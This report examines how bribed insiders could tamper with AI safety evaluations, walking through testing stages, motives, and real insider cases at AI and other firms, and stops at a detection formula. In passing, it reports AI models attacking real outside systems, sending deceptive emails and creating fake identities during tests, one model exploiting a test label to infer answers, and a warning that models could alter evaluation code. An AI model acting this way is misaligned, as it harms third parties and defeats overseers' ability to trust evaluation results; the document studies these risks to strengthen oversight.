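# Insider threats to the integrity of AI safety evaluations, and legal responses to them

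## What are AI safety evaluations, and who can change the results?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do dangerous things, whether it behaves badly, or whether its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run these tests on each new model and use the results to decide whether to release it, who may use it and what protections it needs. They publish many of the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. Every figure in it depends on the people who chose the questions, set up the model, marked the answers and wrote the summary. Many of them are employees of the developer, and others work for contractors or outside testing organisations. An outsider with something to gain could pay one of them to make a dangerous model look safe or a safe one look dangerous. Nobody has publicly documented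 such a payment for an AI safety evaluation, but the opportunity exists and differs between stages of a test.

Evaluations differ in what counts as a good result. A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model performs harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, so a high score signals danger. Other tests look at how a model behaves. For example, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and watched for attempts to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56% of the tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra made none. Tests of safeguards check whether a model's refusals and filters hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreaks, and Sol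 refused 59%. Someone bribed to make a model look safer would therefore try to lower its score on a dangerous-capability test but raise its refusal rate on a jailbreak test.

### How a score becomes a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties.

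OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders and the committee presumably see summaries rather than the model's raw answers.

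OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the numbers behind one such decision. To judge whether Astra had reached High in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how and compared each score with a threshold based on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
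| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests models for developers. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks all the true ones and no others. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to get its threshold.

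The last column gives OpenAI's cautious upper estimate, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show whether the model knows the answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things people mostly learn at the laboratory bench, this method raises Astra's score from 63.33% (38 out of 60 questions) to 90% (54 out of 60). The threshold is 48 questions, or 80%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) leaves out refused questions, which on OpenAI's figures would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. All three ways of counting are open and defensible, but counting refusals as incorrect puts Astra below the threshold, while the other two methods put it above.

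Astra passed two of the four thresholds when refusals were excluded and three when they were included. OpenAI used the cautious count and treated Astra as High in biology, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. As a result, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and at first it planned to open the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers. OpenAI based the rating on public and private benchmarks and on expert-led sessions, in one of which the model built a working attack on a hardened web browser. When a developer draws on this much evidence, bribing someone to falsify one test will seldom change the release decision. It could if the other evidence were thin or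 the result lay close to a threshold. A bribe could also affect the decision if it went to someone who combines the results into one recommendation.

### The stages of a test

Someone has to choose the tasks, prepare the model, run the test, score the answers, analyse the scores and report them. The people with access differ from step to step, and so do the records they leave.

**Choosing the tasks.** Developers' staff share this work with many outsiders. For Astra, OpenAI used questions from SecureBio, built the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and surveyed 14 external experts when it set thresholds for several of its newer biology tests. A person at this stage could make a test too easy or too hard, put the threshold in the wrong place, or leak the questions so that a model meets them in training. The relevant records would be old versions of the question set,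 reviewers' comments and the experts' scores. Tests can also go wrong at this stage by accident. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of hacking skill, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also retired a protein test after staff read the transcripts, which are the full records of what a model wrote and did, and found that some interim versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

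**Preparing the model.** A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training and often keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, as Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Employees decide which snapshot a tester gets, and with which filters and tools. An outside tester mostly has to trust what they say about it. The risk is that the tested model differs from the one that goes on sale. The relevant records are the snapshot's identifier, its settings and the access logs.

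SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates how much the settings matter. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants of the model. One test measured whether a model would help someone evade DNA order screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Nothing suggests bad faith, and the variants with full safeguards refused throughout. But the refusal rate was 2.1% in one configuration and 100% in another, so a reader would need to know which configuration was tested to interpret either figure.

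**Running the test.** Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its 5.1 models in-house and also brought in external evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR tested the next version before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such third-party evaluators are separate from the developer and test its models or review its tests. Whoever runs a test controls how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work and which runs count. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound because better prompts or longer runs might bring out more capability. A half-hearted run therefore produces a low score that looks normal. Such a run leaves traces in the transcripts, the start and stop times and the computing bill.

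**Scoring.** Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need another AI model or a human marker, who may work far from the developer's head office. Anthropic uses crowd workers from data-work platforms for safety evaluation and other tasks. The simplest way to distort results is to record successes as failures or the reverse. This is also among the easiest distortions to trace if the developer keeps the transcripts with the marks, because a second marker can re-mark the same answers.

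**Analysis.** Fewer people work at this stage, and they exercise more judgement. They decide how to treat refusals, which tests to trust and how to interpret borderline figures. In Anthropic's test of whether its model could run a covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from one another and used simulated people as targets. Those grounds are reasonable and Anthropic published them, but an analyst with a hidden motive could offer grounds that sounded just as reasonable. Analysis code, drafts and meeting notes would survive, but they would contain an argument rather than a wrong number, so this stage is harder to police than scoring.

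**Reporting.** Staff write the system card, managers review it, and some outside evaluators publish their own account, as SecureBio did. Someone could leave out a result, misstate it or soften the wording. Drafts and the card's public change log form the record. Readers can also compare an evaluator's separate report with the developer's version.

### Bought insiders, honest mistakes and weak tests

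An insider is a person who could use authorised access to a developer's systems, tests or results to do harm. The term implies no guilt, and it covers contractors and third-party evaluators as well as employees. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses it more narrowly, for a person who has already betrayed an organisation's trust in potentially harmful ways. A bought insider, who fits both definitions, has accepted an outside payment. An outside payment is money or another benefit that the insider receives from someone other than the employer and hides from the employer. Tampering means deliberately changing a safety evaluation or its reported result so that it misleads.

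Martin and Mercer draw on known case histories to list the characteristics on which human insiders differ most, including how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide their actions, and how much they can access. An insider bribed to tamper with a test acts deliberately, secretly, and at someone else's request. Among such insiders, only access varies much, and it depends mainly on the stage at which they work.

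Tampering is deliberate, unlike an honest mistake, but a false score alone does not show which of the two occurred. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised some of Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 carries a similar correction. It had first stated that the company trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but the company had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. The reported scores came from a different set, on which the company had not trained the model. Both companies explained the error in a public change log. A reader who saw only the first version of either document could not have told whether the error was careless or fraudulent. Evidence of fraud would lie mostly outside the test, in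 bank records and messages.

A purchased result would be fairly hard to notice, because even good evaluators get different results for the same model. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own tests for the High level in biology showed a slight decline, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card by the blogger thezvi. Bengio and colleagues also warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected with no human at fault.

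A company can also weaken the tests of its own models. In July 2026, some testers told reporters that they now got days instead of weeks with a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that developers grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, suggested that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

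None of this proves an intention to mislead, and the race to release models and the cost of computing would explain much of it. If a developer did deliberately give a test too few resources, the staff involved would be obeying their employer and taking no outside payment, and the people misled would be customers, regulators and the public. In a bribery case, the developer is a victim, at least at first, because it relies on a result that an insider was bribed to distort. The two wrongs can produce the same misleading system card, but they call for different remedies.

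An AI system could also sabotage an evaluation without any human insider. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, that a model "could alter evaluation code or results".

### Who would pay, and for which result

The motives below are inferences from what a test result sets in motion, since there is no known case to learn from.

A rival developer would usually want an evaluation to exaggerate a model's danger. Astra's Critical rating brought weeks of delay, tighter access and extra checks that OpenAI expected to slow down some legitimate users, and a competitor could benefit from all of these. A rival with a similar model might occasionally want the danger understated, because an alarming result could lead regulators and customers to question both models. Some third-party evaluators serve several companies. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested new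 models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. One bribed person at such an evaluator could affect more than one company's results.

A foreign state could want an evaluation to hide a model's danger or to exaggerate it. If the danger were hidden, a capable hacking tool might go on general sale with weak safeguards, and the state's own hackers could use it. Exaggerating the danger might slow down another country's leading developer. Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. A state could easily afford to pay them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Those prices are for software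 flaws, not test results, but they give a rough idea of what a government will spend on a secret that helps its hackers.

Traders may have a reason to bribe evaluators even if they don't care about AI, because prediction markets let people bet on when a company will release a model. They would want danger hidden if they had bet on an early release and exaggerated if they had bet on a delay. Test results are valuable to these traders before the release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so for four days a handful of people had information that would have interested anyone betting on the date.

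A shareholder in the developer may want danger hidden so that the release goes ahead, while someone who has bet against the shares or owns part of a competitor may want the reverse. But a dangerous-capability test also measures ability, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was both a warning and an advertisement. A shareholder who hoped to sell a stake at a high price might welcome an alarming score, as long as it did not delay the release for long.

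It is probably harder to get people to believe a false alarm than a false reassurance, because high scores lead to further evaluation. After Astra scored 100%, OpenAI built a new benchmark and also drew on expert-led assessments, and a fabricated score would have had to survive both. A reassuring score tends to end the inquiry, so someone who wants to hide a danger needs the false result to hold up only until the release.

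### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer tests a new model on 200 harmful tasks. Under its safety framework, it will not release a model that scores above 25% until it has added stronger safeguards. The model completes 60 tasks, or 30%. A trader who has bet that the release will happen by a certain date pays $50,000 to a contractor who works on the scoring, and the contractor reports 40 completed tasks, or 20%. The developer believes the model is below the limit and releases it on time without the extra safeguards, and the trader wins the bet.

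The limit of 25% corresponds to 50 tasks. The true result is 60 successes and the reported result is 40, so the trader has paid $2,500 for each of the 20 results that changed. The contractor is an insider who took an outside payment of $50,000 and tampered with the results at the scoring stage. If the developer has kept transcripts that the contractor could not edit, they still contain all 60 successes, and anyone who scored them again would find that 20 are missing from the reported score.

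The contractor in the example has more power than one marker would have had over Astra, because the outcome depends on a single test with a single limit. Still, the example is not a wild exaggeration, since the treatment of 16 of the 60 answers on Astra's tacit-knowledge test decided whether the model fell above or below the threshold.

Small changes to the facts would make this a different kind of case. If the contractor had been tired and had marked the same 20 answers wrongly, the developer would have had the same false score but no crime to report. If a manager had told the contractor to mark leniently so that the launch could go ahead, the company would have weakened its own test. If the true score had been 20% and the trader had bet on a delay, the $50,000 would have paid for a false score of 30%.

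In this case, the developer did not get the honest test it paid for, and it released a model that it would have held back under its own rules. The public faces a risk that only the people involved in the bribe know about. The people who took the other side of the trader's bet lost money, though they may never have dealt with the developer.

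## Has an insider been paid to alter an AI safety test?

No case had been publicly documented as of early December 2026. No prosecutor has announced charges against anyone for taking money to change a safety evaluation of an AI model, no developer has reported catching someone doing so, and the reporters who covered the industry closely all year have not published an example. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A case could still have gone unnoticed abroad if it occurred in a country whose courts publish little.

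In a full case, an outsider would pay an insider who has access to an evaluation, and the insider would tamper with the test or its reported result and hide both the payment and the tampering from the employer. Several incidents at AI developers contain some of these elements.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that five people have taken such bribes, and that each had a one-in-ten chance of public exposure, independently of the others. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each had a nine-in-ten chance of exposure, it would be 1 in 100,000. So the lack of reports is reassuring only if bribes of this kind usually come to light. Nobody knows how often they would, but there are reasons to think the figure is low.

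One reason is that a false score alone does not reveal a bribe, and developers have missed far more noticeable events during their own tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. The victim of such an attack may notice and complain, but no victim of an altered test result would know to look for it.

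Companies also have little reason to announce what they find. A developer that discovered an insider had been paid to alter a result would have to reconsider any release that relied on it and explain itself to customers and regulators. It could dismiss the person quietly instead. OpenAI's dismissal of an employee over prediction-market bets became public only because journalists learned of an executive's message to staff.

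The lack of reported cases is some evidence that none has occurred, because few people work on these tests and both the FBI and the press were paying attention to AI companies in 2026. But developers have tied release decisions to safety evaluations only since about 2023, so there has been little time for a bribe to be worth paying, and even less for a case to reach court. The true number of cases may well be zero, but that would be weak evidence about the next few years, when more money will depend on the results.

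### Insiders who profited from secrets

Prediction markets give insiders a direct way to make money from what they know. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, who headed OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information in connection with such markets, including Polymarket. WIRED broke the story in February, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* carried an extract. OpenAI investigated the employee's activity on the sites but has not revealed the person's name or trades, so the amount of any profit and the kind of information involved are unknown. No court has tested OpenAI's finding.

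Much more is public about Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer who had worked for Google since 2014. US prosecutors charged him in May 2026 with using Google's unpublished data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). Each December Google publishes a list of the year's leading searches. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo read the internal figures for 2025 and bet on which people would top the list. He allegedly backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar at first and placed new bets when the data put the singer D4vd ahead. WBJB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reported that most traders gave D4vd almost no chance at the time.

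Gamblers on the chat service Discord remarked on the account's large bets before Google released the list, and one of them recommended the account to people who wanted to know how to bet. FBI investigators later traced the cryptocurrency payments with Polymarket's cooperation. Prosecutors say that Spagnuolo removed the account's username after moving the winnings out. He faces counts of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has brought a separate civil case. On 2 September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. His defence, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), is that he was just gambling, and the allegations remain unproved.

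Google said that Spagnuolo had used a tool open to all its employees, so profiting this way did not require a senior post. He could see the search figures but is not accused of changing them, whereas someone who works on a safety evaluation might be able to both see a result and change it. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to bar users from trading on an event if they hold confidential information about it or could influence the outcome, and an evaluator could fall under both parts.

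Neither case involved a known briber. The insiders apparently bet for themselves, which may partly explain why nobody has found a bought evaluation. Someone who sees a true result before other traders do can make money from it. Falsifying the result adds risk and leaves traces, and it helps only if the true result would lose the bet. Leaks of genuine results are therefore probably more common than sales of false ones. An outsider who has already placed a large bet, or who wants a model released for some other reason, would still have a use for a false result.

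### Spying and theft

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, is awaiting trial on a charge of secretly recording conversations at the company. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), from the Justice Department, summarises the complaint against him. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The company concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.

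An OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found the recorder during a sweep, as Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. OpenAI gradually reduced his access to systems and offices instead of confronting him at once, so as not to disrupt the FBI's investigation, and dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest.

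Prosecutors have not settled on what he stood to gain. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in shares when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family messaged him throughout 2025 and 2026, urging him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. In a filing that month, prosecutors suggested that he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers say that he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and that he had an interview for US citizenship in November.

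Since then, more evidence has emerged that Alfozan made recordings, but not that he was spying. On 23 November prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September. He seemed to have sorted them by date, renamed them by subject and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). But the week before that hearing, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Tse remarked that the case was not, at that point, about spying,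 as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial should begin on 20 January 2027 unless the defence obtains a delay.

Nobody alleges that he interfered with a safety evaluation. OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed customer data, source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But meetings in that room often covered OpenAI's capabilities and technical progress. Someone who listened to enough of them might learn which test result a release depended on and who was responsible for that result. An outsider would need to know both before offering a bribe.

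The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone through a full trial. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, which gave him authorised access to much of what he took. According to the Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The files covered the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models.

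Around June 2022, soon after the copying began, the head of an early-stage Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and in November he agreed to give an investor 7% of it in return for capital. He hid his dealings with both companies from Google. These were outside benefits, but Rongshu offered him a salary for a job, not payment for particular files.

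Google logged file transfers, compared login locations with door badge use, and had software and analysts look for anything odd. It still missed the copying for more than a year. According to the indictment, Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files to a second account in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 earlier files. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

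Three days later Google learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Staff locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the older uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China. The upload records already existed, but nobody had examined them closely until there was another reason to suspect him. An evaluation team that stores every transcript but never checks a sample could miss a false score for just as long.

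In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The evidence included his claims to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling depended on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and he did not apply to the Shanghai programme until late 2023.

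The theft counts stood. Chhabria called the conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and rejected the defence's request for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000 for its losses. Mint reported an additional fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026) reported $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

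Ding's case is the only one here in which a criminal court has reached a verdict, and prosecutors had difficulty proving whom the theft was meant to help. If an insider were paid to falsify an evaluation, investigators would have to explain the payment as well as the false result, and a careful payer would make the two hard to connect.

### Sabotage without a known payment

The closest known case of deliberate tampering happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, before the finished product is tested. The company said the disruption had not affected its commercial projects, and denied online rumours that the sabotage had involved thousands of chips and cost tens of millions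 of dollars. It published its conclusion without explaining how it had traced the interference to the intern.

In November 2024 the company sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Filing the lawsuit did not prove the company's allegations against the intern. Chinese media attributed the sabotage to resentment over how the team shared its computing resources. Nobody has reported that an outsider paid for it.

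The intern allegedly used authorised access to the project to spoil the work in secret, as someone bribed to alter an evaluation would. Spoiled training is easier to notice than a spoiled evaluation, because a failed training run delays researchers and makes them want to know why, while an unexpectedly low score on a dangerous-capability test doesn't delay them and may prompt no questions.

The alleged motive also matters because some people will damage an employer's work without being paid. A developer that looks only for unexplained income would miss them. Someone who already has a grievance might also be easier and cheaper for an outsider to bribe.

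### What contractors can reach

The security company Irregular tests AI models for developers, usually by giving the models hacking tasks in a simulated network. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had uncovered a test in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake. The models hacked into a real website that happened to share its name with the fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

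The UK AI Security Institute had also run tests in which models acted against real targets. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said they came from a few connected behaviours. The models set up fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. Anthropic, which had recently disclosed an incident of its own, called for "stronger, shared standards for how evaluation environments are built and secured", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

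There is no evidence of bribery or deliberate tampering in any of these incidents, and Irregular itself revealed the one in its test. They matter here because a person who sets up a test can change what it measures, even by accident. If someone did this on purpose and called it a mistake, the developer would have many honest mistakes to compare it with.

Months before OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations in 2026, two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, DT Next reported. This was a company decision, and OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously. But if tests run with little supervision, a misbehaving model or a person who alters the results may go unnoticed.

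Another incident involved access to a model rather than a safety test. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor and used that position to help the group gain access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The group apparently wanted to try out a new model, and there was no report that anyone paid the contractor or altered any results. If the report is accurate, a worker at an outside firm helped the group reach a restricted model, which could have happened without wrongdoing by Anthropic's own staff.

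### Which elements each case contains

In the table, "payment" means a benefit from an outsider, so an insider's winnings from a bet do not count. "Tampering" covers any deliberate change to a developer's work, because a narrower definition would leave the column empty.

| Case | Access | Payment | Tampering | Concealment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee and prediction markets | Yes, to confidential information | None known | None known | Unknown | Employer's finding |
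| Spagnuolo, Google | Yes, through a tool open to all staff | None known; alleged winnings of $1.2 million | None alleged | Alleged | Charged; asks court to dismiss |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Employee, but not allowed in the room | None known; alleged recruitment by a Saudi royal | None alleged | Alleged | Charged; pleaded not guilty |
| Ding, Google | Yes, through his job | Job offer, then investment in his own company | None | Yes | Convicted of theft; appealing |
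| ByteDance intern | Yes, to a research project | None known | Alleged, of training and not of a test | Alleged | Employer's claim in a civil suit |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Yes, as outside tester | None known | None; a mistake | None known | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, through a contractor | None known | None known | Reported | Press report; Anthropic investigated |

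No case involves an insider, payment, tampering and an AI safety test together. Ding had access, outside offers and a good deal to hide, but he copied Google's files without altering them. ByteDance says its intern secretly damaged a project, but apparently nobody paid the intern to do it. Nobody in any of these cases is known to have deliberately changed the result of a safety evaluation.

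## How can developers deter and catch staff who take bribes?

Criminals have bribed employees in other industries, and some of the sums are public. These cases give some idea of what a bribe costs and how an employer finds out, although the bribers mostly wanted customer data or network access, and nobody in the best-known cases falsified a test.

### What criminals have paid

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, received an email from someone who claimed to have its customers' data and demanded money not to publish it. Coinbase (2025) told the US securities regulator that this person appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support jobs abroad to collect records they could open for their work. The records included home addresses, images of passports and account balances, which help criminals pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over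 cryptocurrency. The attacker demanded $20 million, according to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*. The company refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attacker's arrest and conviction.

In a lawsuit against TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing firm with a service centre in Indore, India, lawyers for the customers allege that workers there received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. One worker allegedly took as many as 200 photographs a day, worth $40,000 at that price, and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone, as Weiss (2025) reported in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*. According to a summary of the complaint on the website of another exchange, MEXC, the bribes totalled $500,000 or more, or a year's pay for over 100 employees in India. On those figures, a worker earned less than $5,000 a year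 and could make as much from 25 photographs.

TaskUs says the allegations are entirely without merit and that it found only two employees who stole data. The lawyers, relying on a former employee, allege that team leaders took part and that TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore because it could not tell who was involved. *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New York narrowed the claims in July 2026.

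Coinbase's monitoring caught some of the thefts in the months before the email. It flagged support workers who opened records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. But Coinbase concluded that these incidents were part of one campaign only after the email arrived. It paid $311.2 million in customer reimbursements and legal costs during 2025, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That December, its chief executive announced the arrest in India of a former customer service agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

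A smaller case came to light in November 2025 at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. A hacking group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted pictures of the company's internal screens and falsely claimed to have broken in. Arghire's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* reports that the company had dismissed an insider the month before, after an internal investigation found that he had shared pictures of his screen, and had passed the case to law enforcement. The hackers told reporters that they had agreed to pay $25,000 for access to the network, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, but they are the only source for that figure.

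The largest offer went to an employee who turned it down. In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian on a tourist visa, repeatedly met an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada and asked him to put malicious software on the company's network, so that Kriuchkov and his associates could copy Tesla's data and threaten to publish it. He promised the employee $1 million once the software was in place and gave him a disposable phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The employee told Tesla, which promptly called the FBI, according to the department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Kriuchkov was sentenced to ten months in custody, nearly all of which he had already served, and had to repay about $14,825 before his deportation. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported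 After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* reported that the judge put the offer at $500,000 and did not address the $1 million figure.

Criminals usually offer smaller bribes of $3,000 to $15,000 for one-off access or a particular piece of information, according to findings by the security company Check Point reported in @IT's *サイバー犯罪者は企業の従業員をいくらで「闇堕ち」させるのか？* (2026). Some want false records, which is closer to tampering with an evaluation. One offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information, and others look for people to inflate ratings on review sites or falsify delivery confirmations, according to research by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, reported in ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) also lists manipulating shipments among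 the uses of bribed employees.

Nobody has published a figure for what it would cost to bribe someone to falsify a safety evaluation. Thousands of people can photograph a customer's account, but few can change the score that a release depends on, so the bribe would probably reflect how much the buyer expected to gain.

### When a bribe becomes tempting

A rough calculation helps to explain why one person might accept an offer that another would ignore. Suppose that people care only about money. A bribe then tempts them if it is larger than the chance of detection multiplied by what they would lose, which includes their job, any shares they have yet to receive and their future earnings in the field:

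bribe > chance of detection × loss

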